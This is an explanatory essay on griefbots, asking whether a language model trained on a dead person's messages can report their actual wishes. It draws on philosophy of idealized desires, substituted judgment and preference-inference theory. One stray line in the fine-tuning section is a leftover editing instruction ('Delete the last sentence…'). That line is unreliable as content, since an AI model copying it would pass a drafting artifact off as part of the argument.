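# Can a model speak for a dead person? Personality proxies and the person's actual wishes

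## How a proxy of a dead person is built and what it is asked to do

A personality proxy is a language model given one person's messages, writings and recordings so that it answers new questions as that person. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word.) When the person has died and the users are bereaved, the proxy is usually called a griefbot or deadbot. Some griefbots only exchange text, while others use a copy of the dead person's voice or appear as a moving picture. Several companies sell griefbots by monthly subscription.

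Suppose a daughter types "Dad, should we sell the house?" to a proxy of her father. The reply is short, the way he wrote, with a joke about the gutters and a suggestion to wait until spring. That advice may be based on a message in which he talked about selling, or on what thousands of strangers have written about selling houses, reworded in his vocabulary. The daughter can't tell which from the reply, because it would read the same either way. Its fluency is good evidence that the model has picked up how he wrote, but almost no evidence of what he wanted done with the house.

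People want to ask such questions. When Michael Bommer was dying of colon cancer, his wife told him one of the things she would miss most was being able to ask him questions whenever she wanted, according to CBS News' *AI simulations of loved ones help some mourners cope with grief*.

### From a life record to an answer

The builder first collects a life record, meaning the messages, letters, recordings and other traces the person left. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, distinguish the "data donor", who left these traces, from the "data recipient", who holds them, often because the two wrote to each other. So a daughter's record of her father is mostly what he wrote to her.

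These records can be large. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 of them after cleaning. They merged messages sent within two minutes of each other, paired each remark with a reply that came within five minutes, and removed repetitive or uninformative replies such as acknowledgements. These choices are sensible for training a chatbot, but they might remove an "ok" that answered a question about selling the house. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, says in NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that the way a builder combines several sources can be very arbitrary, and that repeating the same process the next day might give an entirely different result.

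The simplest method is to describe the person in a prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4 for 16 bereaved participants, who had each filled in a short survey about the dead person's traits and way of talking. Jed Brubaker, one of the researchers, told CBS News (*AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*) that a single prompt on a free ChatGPT account gives "a reasonable, although thin representation". This method doesn't require any of the dead person's own words. The model works from a relative's description, and the base model (the general language model before anyone adds personal data) fills in whatever the description leaves out.

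A builder can also paste in real messages. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) gave several models 15 to 38 messages from the person they were to imitate, along with stored memories. The output tended to be too polished and much too enthusiastic. Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may well do better on tone, but that wouldn't add any information about the house.

**Retrieval.** Ten years of messages may not fit in a prompt, or may cost too much to process again at every turn. In retrieval, a search program finds the passages that seem relevant to the question and adds only those to the prompt. Hattori (2026), in *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, tested this search step alone on one user's 358,896 messages from LINE, a messaging app. Hattori split the messages into 22,329 chunks, starting a new session after any silence of more than three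 hours, and had a model summarize each chunk. A search that combined word matching with similarity of meaning worked best. Its "recall at 5" was 0.697, meaning that the top five results included, on average over 100 questions, 69.7% of the chunks containing the answer. This score is probably slightly too high, because Hattori picked the best of 126 configurations using the same 100 questions.

The search did worst on the 17 questions whose evidence was scattered across many conversations, such as questions about trends or changes of feeling. The question about the house is of this kind. He may have complained about the stairs one winter, worried about the mortgage another year, and mentioned at some other time that he'd like to be nearer the grandchildren. If the search returns only two of these remarks, the model bases its answer on those two, and the reader can't tell from the reply that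 there was a third.

Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they built a system that stores memories in layers. A language model condenses conversations into individual memories, merges related ones, and writes general statements summarizing them (several years of quiz tournaments become one line about competitive quizzing). During a chat, a second model picks the relevant general statements, retrieves the memories they summarize, and passes on up to seven of them. This helped with personal questions, although smaller models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. The system also adds a layer of interpretation between the record and the answer, so a statement like "He was attached to the house" could be a model's summary of three jokes.

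**Fine-tuning.** The builder trains the base model further on the person's own text, which changes its weights. In Shi and colleagues' version, each training example is a conversation up to some point plus the reply the person actually sent, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The computing cost less than five dollars, and 500 examples were enough to match their best prompted model. Guo and colleagues also tried retraining all the weights and got substantially worse results.

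Fine-tuned models have their own defect: they jump between topics or switch opinions in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data, because real chats depend on outside events that the text doesn't mention.

(Delete the last sentence of the paragraph above: it is a drafting slip in the first person. The section continues here.)

The training target matters more when the proxy is asked about the house. Fine-tuning trains the proxy to produce the message the person would most likely have sent next, so if a man threatened to burn the house down whenever the roof leaked, his proxy will make the same threat.

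Builders often fine-tune a model and then add retrieval or a memory system. Guo and colleagues asked five versions built from the same archive whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones.

| Source of the answer | Answer, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| The volunteer | Big cities, for the variety of people and the exposure |
| Fine-tuning only | A tough one, both have their appeal; what about you? |
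| Retrieval only | Envies the opportunities, but competition is intense; what about you? |
| Memory system only | Leans toward big cities, sometimes wants a quiet town |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | Probably big cities, which offer more possibilities |
| Fine-tuning and memory system | Small cities are too slow; would rather work elsewhere |

The answers from the two combined builds agree with the volunteer's position, but neither includes the volunteer's reason. Both research teams also ran their models with settings that make the choice of each word partly random, so the same proxy can give different answers to the same question.

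A builder can exclude the base model entirely. Ray Kurzweil's chatbot of his father, "Fredbot", responds only with exact quotations from his father's surviving writings (Morris and Brubaker, 2024, *Generative Ghosts*). It therefore cannot answer questions about subjects his father never wrote about.

### Style, facts and wishes

A proxy may reproduce a person's style (vocabulary, humor, message length), the facts of their life, or their wishes. Its fidelity, or how closely its answers match the person's own, can be high for one of these and low for another. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where style matters most, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences. *REALTALK* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one speaker captured that speaker's style, including emotion and empathy, but left content similarity largely unchanged.

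None of these methods trains a model on considered wishes, meaning what a person wants after informed reflection. Guo and colleagues tested opinions with questions such as "do you care more about facts or opinions when you read news?" Deciding whether to sell a house, by contrast, involves weighing money against memories and one child's needs against another's. Unless the person left a clear instruction, the base model has to infer the wish from whatever facts and remarks it is given.

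How much this matters depends on the use. A proxy meant to comfort a mourner relies mostly on style, and a wrong date does little harm. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) proposes adding avatars to the empty chair exercise, in which a mourner addresses the dead person as if present, and treats the exchange as a kind of fiction. Manning and colleagues' participants also cared more about emotional resonance than factual accuracy.

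A proxy used for remembrance has to get the facts right. *Remember You* (2026) examines how users help construct the memory of the dead through a deadbot. An invented story about a grandfather's youth can enter that memory as easily as a true one, and a grandchild who never met him has nothing to check it against.

A proxy used for decisions needs to reflect the dead person's actual wishes. A convincing imitation of their style may make things worse by making a guess seem authoritative. Morris and Brubaker mention AI ghosts that arbitrate disputes over a will. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, worry about people who make life decisions "because my AI mom said so".

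Users move between these purposes with the same proxy. Rolling Stone's *KI-Chatbots halten Verstorbene am Leben. Aber sollten sie das?* describes Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician who paid $30 for a chatbot of his late cousin, made from descriptions, shared memories and photos. He chats with it about his cousin's blues band and about relationship advice. Anthony insists he is only talking to a character.

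### The design of a "generative ghost"

Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for an AI system that represents a dead person, produces new content, and may also take actions. They list seven design choices: who creates or authorizes it, whether it starts before or after the death, whether it presents itself as the person, whether there is one ghost or several, whether it changes after the death, whether it has a body, and whether it represents a human or an animal.

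The choice between a static and an evolving ghost bears most directly on the house sale. A static ghost keeps the interests and character the person had at death. It can't take into account his widow's later illness or this year's prices unless someone types them in. An evolving ghost takes in new events, and Morris and Brubaker warn that it may eventually diverge substantially from the person. Justin Harrison, founder of the griefbot company You, Only Virtual, told ABC News that when he had strep throat after his mother's death, his "virtual mom" nagged him to rest and drink fluids, according to Good Morning America. That advice is a safe guess for most mothers, but a person's view on selling a house can't be guessed as safely.

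Designers also choose whether the proxy speaks in the first or third person. A "reincarnation" speaks as the dead person ("I'd sell"), while a "representation" describes them in the third person. A representation can keep the record separate from inference by replying, for example, "he complained about the stairs in 2019 and never mentioned selling", whereas "I'd sell" doesn't show which is which. Manning and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the first person, and some talked to the third-person version as if it were their relative.

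### From the Roman bot to monthly subscriptions

Spitale and Germani date the early prototypes to the mid-2010s. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Around the same time the journalist James Vlahos built a "Dadbot" to preserve his dying father's stories, and the project later grew into the company HereAfter AI.

Simulations of dead people drew wider attention in 2021, when the press reported that Joshua Barbeau had used a website called Project December to chat with a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death. The site ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska write that OpenAI reportedly ended the site's access for breaking safety guidelines, and that Project December came back with its own technology. In 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident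 in Arizona, made a video avatar of him that spoke words of forgiveness to his killer at the sentencing.

HealthDay's *AI Can Create 'Ghosts' Of Lost Loved Ones* (July 2026) lists HereAfter AI, Project December and Séance AI as available services. CBS News gives prices of $24 a month for three avatars from re;memory and $19.99 a month for Séance AI's talking pictures. Custom likenesses can cost thousands of dollars, according to CP24's *How AI-powered 'deadbots' are bringing loved ones back to life* (2025). The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes a report in Nature that counts more than half a dozen ready-made platforms. Developers claim millions of users, according to the same report. Some customers now prepare their own proxies. Westword's *Artificial resurrection* describes seriously ill parents who upload memories and record speeches for weddings they won't live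 to see.

### Nobody left to correct it

Guo and colleagues could compare their five builds with a true answer because the volunteer was alive to give one. A living father could read "wait until spring" and object that he wants the house sold now, or that he has changed his mind. After his death, he can't confirm or correct the answer. Tomasz Hollanek told Poland's PAP news agency that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, and that a chatbot can speak in their name without their approval (Polskie Radio, 2025).

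Relatives then have to correct the proxy by choosing the messages, writing the description and rejecting replies that sound wrong. They can catch some errors because they know how the person talked. One man in Manning and colleagues' study almost ended his session because the ghost of his stepfather called him "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used. But the daughter who asks about the house does so because she doesn't know what her father would have wanted, so she can't catch a wrong answer in the same way.

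## What a dead person's "actual wishes" could mean

The daughter who asks her father's proxy about the house wants to know what he would have wanted. That could mean several things, and in a more complicated family they can lead to different answers. Suppose she has a brother, and he and their father stopped speaking six years before the father's death because the father believed his son had stolen money from his mother. In fact, the mother had lent her son the money and was too embarrassed to admit it. She now owns the house and has to choose between selling it and letting her son move in, and she wants to do what her husband wanted.

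### One house, four answers

The simplest thing to look for is what he said. A year after the quarrel, he wrote to his daughter, "Your brother will never live in this house." Finding this message answers the question. But he wrote it to the child who had taken his side, and he might have put it differently to an old friend. Kurzweil and Story observe in *Chatbots of the dead* that people don't really speak in a single voice, and give the example of a grandfather whose cover letters sound nothing like his letters to his family.

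It is harder to establish what the father would have said if someone had asked him whether his son could come back to look after his wife. His answer might have depended on who asked and when. *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) lists several ways to imagine how patients who can't make their own decisions would decide. We could imagine the person at the last moment they were able to decide, when they were most capable, as they characteristically behaved, or in better conditions than they ever had. The father might have refused and changed the subject at fifty, but in his last week he might have told his wife to do whatever made her life easier.

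Broström also warns against confusing a preference about a hypothetical situation with a hypothetical preference. If the father once said "sell the place when I'm gone", that was an actual preference, although it concerned the future. But he never formed a preference about his son nursing his wife there. Researchers who test a digital twin (a model of a living person) against that person's replies are testing it only on preferences the person has formed and reported.

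His considered wishes may contradict every message he sent on the subject. He thought his son was a thief, but if he had learned about the loan and had a quiet week to think, he might well have wanted his son home. Matching his messages perfectly would then make a proxy wrong about his considered wishes.

Finally, the family might ask what the father would want now if he had lived. Since the funeral, the son has visited every week and the mother has fallen ill. But the son may have come back only because his father died, and nobody would be discussing the house if the father still lived in it. Imagining him alive may therefore remove the facts he is supposed to respond to. Broström mentions a similar puzzle about patients, which he thinks a few clarifications can deal with: if the patient had been competent, there would usually have been no life support to refuse. Here the family could imagine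 the father visiting the present with his old outlook and hearing the news. What he would think after living through those years is a different question, because they might have softened him or made him worse.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) draws a related distinction between what a person's later self would decide, if it could be present now, and what that later self would be glad someone had decided. It discusses Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed it. If she had died after refusing, her life record would have contained the refusal but not the later view, and there would have been no later self to hold that view.

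The better-informed or later wish doesn't obviously take priority. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the standard view in medicine as a "right to be wrong": doctors should respect a competent adult's refusal of treatment even if they know the patient will regret it. By the same reasoning, if the father had owned the house and left it to his daughter in a valid will, a confident prediction that he would have regretted this wouldn't cancel the will. The case for looking beyond his words is much stronger when he made no decision, or when his words rested on a clear mistake like the one about the money.

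### Wishing he could let it go

Informed reflection can begin without new information. In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do or have something (first-order desires) from desires about one's own desires (second-order desires). His best-known example is an addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt thought the desire a person wants to be moved by matters most, because the person identifies with it.

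The father might have been in this position. He wanted to keep his son out, and one night he wrote to a friend, "I wish I could let it go." On Frankfurt's view, that line may reveal more about his actual wishes than forty angry messages. A fine-tuned proxy would probably give the angry messages more weight because they are more typical of him.

But a desire may not get extra authority from being about another desire. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, using the case of a woman who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are just desires, and it isn't clear why the second should override the first. Perhaps the father's anger expressed his real convictions about honesty, and he wrote that he wished to let it go because he felt he ought to say so to a churchgoing friend.

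Frankfurt answered that a person can end the conflict by committing decisively to one of their desires. This helps if the father made such a commitment. If he died still torn, a proxy can describe the conflict but can't make the commitment for him.

### A better-informed father

Another group of philosophers asks what a person would want with better information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would be bad for her. "Full information" accounts therefore say that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew, in vivid detail, what each option would be like.

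Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed two influential versions. Brandt (1979) proposed keeping only the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant available information. Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. The two can give different results. A fully informed father has no reason to sit down and hear his son's side, because he already knows it, but he would still want his uninformed self to have that conversation. Loeb (1995) argues that Railton's version better explains why information should improve a desire, but only by weakening the connection between people's good and what moves them. Loeb recommends abandoning the whole approach.

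These theories describe what is good *for* the person, while the father's wishes about the house mostly concern his wife and children. Defenders of the theories have always accepted that some informed desires have nothing to do with one's own good, as when someone knowingly makes a sacrifice. The idea of an informed version of the person also applies to such wishes, and so do the objections to it.

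*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) disputes the claim that one informed self could compare very different lives. To judge whether the father should have reconciled with his son, this self would need to know what each life was like from the inside. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument as a choice between two ways of finding out. The informed self could live the lives one after another, but then the memory of ten good years with his son would change how the lonely life felt. Or he could live each life with his memory of the others wiped, but then his verdicts might conflict and something would have to combine them. Sobel also raises the possibility that the informed self would be so superior that he would despise the actual person and wish him dead. He writes that the limits idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value"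 (quoted in Murphy 1999).

Connie Rosati calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts (Rosati, 1995) and raises an objection that applies to the father. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person may not care about what their better-informed self cares about. Understanding what the quarrel did to the son takes empathy. If the father had little empathy, his advisor would need much more, and the father might find the advice as irrelevant as someone who hates chocolate would find a recommendation for chocolate pie. She adds that an advisor who could appreciate both a sensitive life and an obtuse one from the inside would no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference for either.

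Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't show that such an advisor is impossible. He also points out that her arguments only work against an advisor who knows everything there is to know, and that she might accept the result if the advisor knew only what the person is capable of knowing. Gwern similarly observes that Sobel's argument depends on the informed self never making a mistake, and that most of the problem disappears without that requirement. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information version against another of Rosati's objections, that it can't account for ideals that conflict with a person's current motives. He replies that those ideals count among the person's motives.

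David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out in the 2009 paper, asks why anyone should idealize a person's wishes at all. He compares idealizing to repairing a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's wishes determine what is good for them, there seems to be nothing for a corrected wish to track more accurately. Sobel replies that information lets someone respond to what an option is really like instead of to a false picture of it. This seems right for the father and the loan, because he was angry about a theft that hadn't happened.

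That suggests a fairly modest standard for considered wishes: what this man, with his own temper and capacity for sympathy, would have wanted if he had been calm and had known the facts he could have taken in. It avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections, which depend on the advisor being nearly omniscient. A relative can also try to apply it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the more ambitious idea to all of humanity in "coherent extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal in alignment theory (the study of how to give AI systems the right goals). Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and were "more the people we wished we were". It combines informed desires with Frankfurt's desires about desires, and Gwern notes that Sobel's objections may apply to it too.

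### When there is no answer to find

Even the modest standard works only if the father, when calm and informed, would have wanted something in particular. There may be no such wish for a question he never faced, and in that case a larger archive could not uncover one.

The argument is that "He would have wanted his son to move in" is a claim about circumstances that never occurred, so its truth depends on how one fills in those circumstances. Suppose a month of talks with his priest would have led the father to forgive his son, while a month with his brother, who holds grudges of his own, would have confirmed his anger. Neither man would tell him anything false, and after either month he would be sure that he finally saw the matter clearly. If nothing about the father makes one of these months the right one to imagine, there is no fact about which answer is his.

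Carlsmith makes the same point with a novel that contains no falsehoods but would turn its reader into an egoist. It is unclear whether becoming fully informed includes reading it. Asking which process the person would prefer may not help, since they may be undecided about that too. The problem also arises in medicine, where relatives often have to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, call the usual wording of that standard "indeterminate in content" because it doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient is. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the best answer to a question about a person's future preferences may be "it depends".

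Indeterminacy is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A search of the father's papers could settle whether he ever wrote to his son, but if his wish is indeterminate, no search will help. A proxy that reports a 70% chance that he'd agree is then estimating something that may not exist. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* reports that two commentators, Sulmasy and Snyder, complain of "false accuracy" in claims about what a patient would have wanted.

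Still, some answers are better than others. Carlsmith points out that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair it takes. Very few idealized versions of a person would want to spend their lives eating bricks. The father put his wife's comfort first for thirty years, and he would still have done so after a month with the priest or a month with his brother. So "don't force her out of the house" is his wish in a perfectly good sense, and a proxy that recommends an immediate sale over her objections is wrong. But different versions of the father may disagree about whether the son should get the spare room, half the proceeds or only an apology. One commenter on Gwern's post suggests that when some informed selves recommend one life and others another, we should conclude that neither is better for the person. That seems roughly right for the question of what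 the son should get.

So settled values can determine many answers but not all of them, and it would be useful to know which ones. To find out, a builder might ask the proxy the same question fifty times, varying the order of the facts and who is asking. But agreement among the answers could come from the base model, which was trained on many stories about families who reconcile, and disagreement could come from randomness in the model's word selection. Stable answers from the proxy are therefore much weaker evidence that the father had a settled view than thirty years of his own conduct.

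### Predicting a choice and making one

A living father could settle an open question by making a choice. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become, and that they have to create themselves through their choices. The dead can no longer choose, and even a perfect prediction of what they would have chosen is not a choice they made.

If the daughter had sold her father's car without asking while he was alive, he could have complained that the decision was his, even if she had correctly predicted that he would agree. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, use this kind of case against the common view that substituted judgment preserves a patient's autonomy. Deciding for competent people exactly as they would have decided usually seems paternalistic, which is the opposite of respecting their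 autonomy. It is unclear why the same procedure should count as a milder form of respect once they can no longer object.

Broström and Johansson argue that the usual reasons for letting people choose for themselves don't apply when a surrogate decides on a patient's behalf and tries to choose as the patient would have. One reason is that people often know their own interests best, but a surrogate may be no better at working out what the patient would have chosen than at judging directly what would be good for them. Another is that people take responsibility for their choices, but the surrogate is the one responsible here, even if the patient would have made the same decision. Stephen Darwall holds that a competent person's choice deserves respect because the person has the authority to make claims on others. Neither a patient who can no longer make such claims nor a dead person is exercising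 that authority.

The gap is even clearer for consent and forgiveness. Consenting creates a permission that didn't exist before, and a prediction that someone would have consented doesn't create it. Forgiving someone means giving up a grievance, and normally only the person who holds the grievance can do that. Suppose the son types an apology and receives the reply "I forgive you." If the proxy is accurate, he has learned that his father would have forgiven him. That may matter enormously to him, but his father hasn't forgiven him. The same is true of the avatar of Christopher Pelkey in the Arizona courtroom. His family may have been entirely right about what he would have said to his killer, but they imagined his forgiveness, and he couldn't withdraw it.

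Many bioethicists disagree with at least part of this. They hold that someone who spent a lifetime making their own decisions has a claim to have their values guide what happens once they can't decide, and that an accurate prediction honors that claim. Wilkinson and colleagues say that substituted judgment arguably respects patients by virtue of their former autonomy, but that this is questionable when the surrogate often gets the answer wrong, which is a reason to want better predictors. Some critics hold that a decision respects the patient only if it rests on reasons the patient would have relied on or endorsed. A proxy that recommends letting the son move in because most families do so would fail that test even if the father would have agreed.

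The counter-view seems persuasive about why the prediction should matter. The mother who asks what her husband wanted is treating him as someone whose view counts, and she would be treating him worse if she didn't care whether she got it right. Broström himself suggests something close to this, that substituted judgments can express respect for a person without extending that person's self-determination. But the choice about the house is still the mother's, and the prediction is a reason for her to consider, not a decision by her husband. It may be a strong reason, and she can weigh it against her own need for company or money.

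### Whether a mistake can wrong the dead

All this assumes that representing the father accurately matters, and one might wonder to whom. George Pitcher asked in a 1984 article, "How is it possible for so much dust to be wronged?", a line Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*.

Pitcher's answer, as Hauskeller (2017) explains it, is that the victim is the "ante-mortem person", the man as he was when alive. Pitcher starts with wronging, which is easier to accept than harming. If a daughter promises her dying father that she will look after her mother and never does, she seems to have wronged the living man to whom she made the promise. Pitcher then argues that events after his death can also harm the living man.

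Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others*, also published in 1984, defends a similar view in terms of interests. A person has an interest in being well thought of by people they respect, and slandering them to those people damages that interest even if they never hear about it. Feinberg thought the same could be true of interests that outlast a person, such as an interest in their reputation or in how their children fare.

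Critics object that the two cases aren't alike. The living victim of a secret slander exists while it spreads, and may one day lose a friend because of it. A dead man has no experiences and no condition that could get worse, and an event this year can't damage a life that has already ended. Pitcher denied that posthumous harm requires an event to change the past. If the world ended during the next presidency, he wrote, it would already be true that the current president was the second to last. In the same way, a later betrayal could make it true that the father's hopes for his family were always going to fail. Critics can reply that this shows only that a new description fits him, not that his life went worse. In *Welfare and Harm After Death*, Levenbook further defends posthumous harm but admits that the case is incomplete.

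We can see which of a proxy's mistakes are most serious without settling that dispute. If the proxy attributes to the father a sentence he never wrote, it misstates a plain fact about what he wrote. On Pitcher's and Feinberg's view, this could harm his interest in how his family remembers him. A bad guess about his considered wishes could defeat them only where his values settled the answer, as they did about his wife's comfort. Whatever the family chose to do with the spare room, it might not go against any wish of his, but it would still misrepresent him if it told the son "Dad decided this."

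The son also has an interest in what the model produces, whether or not the dead can have interests. If it produces "I never forgave you" in his father's voice, based on messages about a theft that never happened, the son has to live with having read it.

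## What a life record can and cannot settle

A proxy has to infer a dead person's wishes from what that person said and did. Suppose a man lived an hour's drive from his brother for twenty years and never visited him. After the man's death, the brother asks the proxy, "Did you ever want to see me?" The man may not have cared about his brother, or he may have owed him money and been too ashamed to face him. He would have stayed away in either case, so even a complete record of his weekends can't settle whether he wanted to see his brother.

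### The same behavior, opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. Their field is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behavior. They describe a person with two functions, neither of which an observer can see. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behavior, and it contains all the person's biases, fears and habits. What the person does in every situation, π, results from applying the planner to the wants:

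p(R) = π

The observer knows π and is looking for R. For the two brothers, at least three combinations produce the same twenty years.

| What he wanted | How he made decisions | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Not to see his brother | He did what he wanted | Stayed home |
| To see his brother | Shame made him avoid what he wanted | Stayed home |
| Either | He never went anywhere on weekends | Stayed home |

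Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that any wants are compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning wants into actions. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the wants and always produces the observed behavior, as with a man who stays home every weekend whatever he wants. They also show that a person who pursues certain goals behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goals and always acts against them. The ashamed man, who did the opposite of what he wanted on one subject, is a mild case of this.

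More data won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. A proxy could therefore predict every message the man would ever have sent and still not answer the brother's question. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* draws a comparison with physics, where if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use to make them. But it matters a great deal to the brother whether indifference or shame kept the man at home.

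The simplest explanation of a man's life record may not describe what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both his wants and the planner that turned them into actions. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd, such as "he wanted nothing and just behaved like this" or "he wanted exactly whatever he did". A realistic description is longer because it must specify how strongly shame affected him and on which subjects. A description with all his wants reversed is also about as short as the realistic one.

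This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. It depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic descriptions are never among the simplest. Even if it fails, simplicity doesn't seem like a good guide to understanding families. "He didn't care" is simpler than "he cared, but he was ashamed", but it is often wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely work out each other's wishes and often agree about them. They reconcile this with the theorem by concluding that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that these assumptions can't come from observing behavior alone.

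### Which assumptions help

The most familiar assumption is that people do what they want. Economists rely on it when they infer preferences from choices, and a proxy that relied on it would reply that the man didn't care. Armstrong and Mindermann object that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

Even if the man was perfectly rational, his choices don't fully reveal what he wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the probabilities of someone's choices determine only the differences in value between the options. He preferred staying home to visiting overall, but he might have longed to see his brother and stayed away because he dreaded the conversation slightly more.

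A builder can instead assume specific kinds of mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who hold false beliefs and give too much weight to the immediate future. Such a model allows that the man wrongly expected his brother to turn him away, or that every month he planned to go the next month. Human subjects who were asked to infer preferences from the same choices also explained some of them by systematic mistakes, so the models capture something of how relatives would reason about the man.

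The builder may assume the wrong mistake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how far real behavior can depart from the assumed model before the inferred goals become faulty, and notes that no simple model fully captures how preferences lead to behavior. If the builder assumes the man procrastinated when he was actually indifferent, the proxy will tell the brother about a longing the man never had.

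Some helpful assumptions are so ordinary that nobody would think to write them down. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others concern how to resolve a person's inner conflicts, for instance by ranking moral values above tastes or setting aside unconscious prejudices and fears. If we set aside the man's shame, he wanted to see his brother, but if we count it as part of what he wanted, he preferred to stay away.

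Medicine also faces the choice between following a person's deeper values and following what they would actually have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposed Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own data to predict their treatment preferences when they can no longer decide. Under the proposal, P4 should follow the patient's deeper values, so a morbid fear of needles shouldn't rule out intravenous drugs. This seems sensible, but a record of refused injections fits a phobia and a considered objection equally well, and someone has to decide which it was before the model can set the refusals aside.

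Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help more than the decision itself. In a poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in both cases, but knowing how she reasoned would help us tell which she wanted. For the man and his brother, similar evidence would be an unsent letter, or a train ticket that he bought and cancelled the night before. We would still have to assume that he meant what he wrote, but most people would readily accept that.

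When a builder doesn't state assumptions, the base model supplies them from the family stories in its training data. Its interpretation of the man can then be plausible but reflect those stories rather than him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, so a model that learned mostly from one culture's stories may misinterpret a family from another.

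### What gets into the record

People also speak and write for particular audiences and in particular moods. Suppose a woman has died and her children have to choose between burial and cremation. She once told her priest that she'd like to lie beside her parents, but at a party she told her friends to scatter her ashes off the pier. After an argument with the undertaker over the bill for her husband's funeral, she wrote to her son, "Just put me out with the recycling." A relative who knows the circumstances of each remark can judge how much weight to give it.

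A model fine-tuned on a dead person's messages may not be able to speak for them. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that this fine-tuning discards who the person was talking to, when they wrote and whether they were joking. Builders could add some of this context to the training text, such as a date or the recipient's name, but the person is unlikely to have labeled their jokes.

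Frequent repetition of a view can also be misleading. Marchegiani imagines a patient, also called Alice, who belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralyzed people as a sin. Her messages repeat this view many times. She recently began to doubt it and told a close friend, but kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. As with the father's angry messages about his son, a fine-tuned model would probably favor the more frequent view. Giving extra weight to private or recent messages doesn't fix this, because Alice expressed both views recently and in private.

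Earp and colleagues reply to a similar complaint, that people present a curated version of themselves on social media. They point out that formal planning for future medical care has the same problem, since people may emphasize family and religion and play down their wish for personal freedom. They also cite evidence that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person. These are good reasons not to exclude a whole category of messages, but they don't help a builder identify which of Alice's two views was sincere.

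Other things never enter the record. Someone may leave ten thousand messages about lunch, lifts and the weather but none about their own funeral. A remark about someone else's funeral is weak evidence of their own wishes. If a woman called her neighbor's cremation "lovely", she may have been comforting the widow. Her silence about her own funeral is hard to interpret too. She may never have thought about it, she may have found it too painful to discuss, or her whole family may have known she wanted to be buried, so nobody had any reason to write it down.

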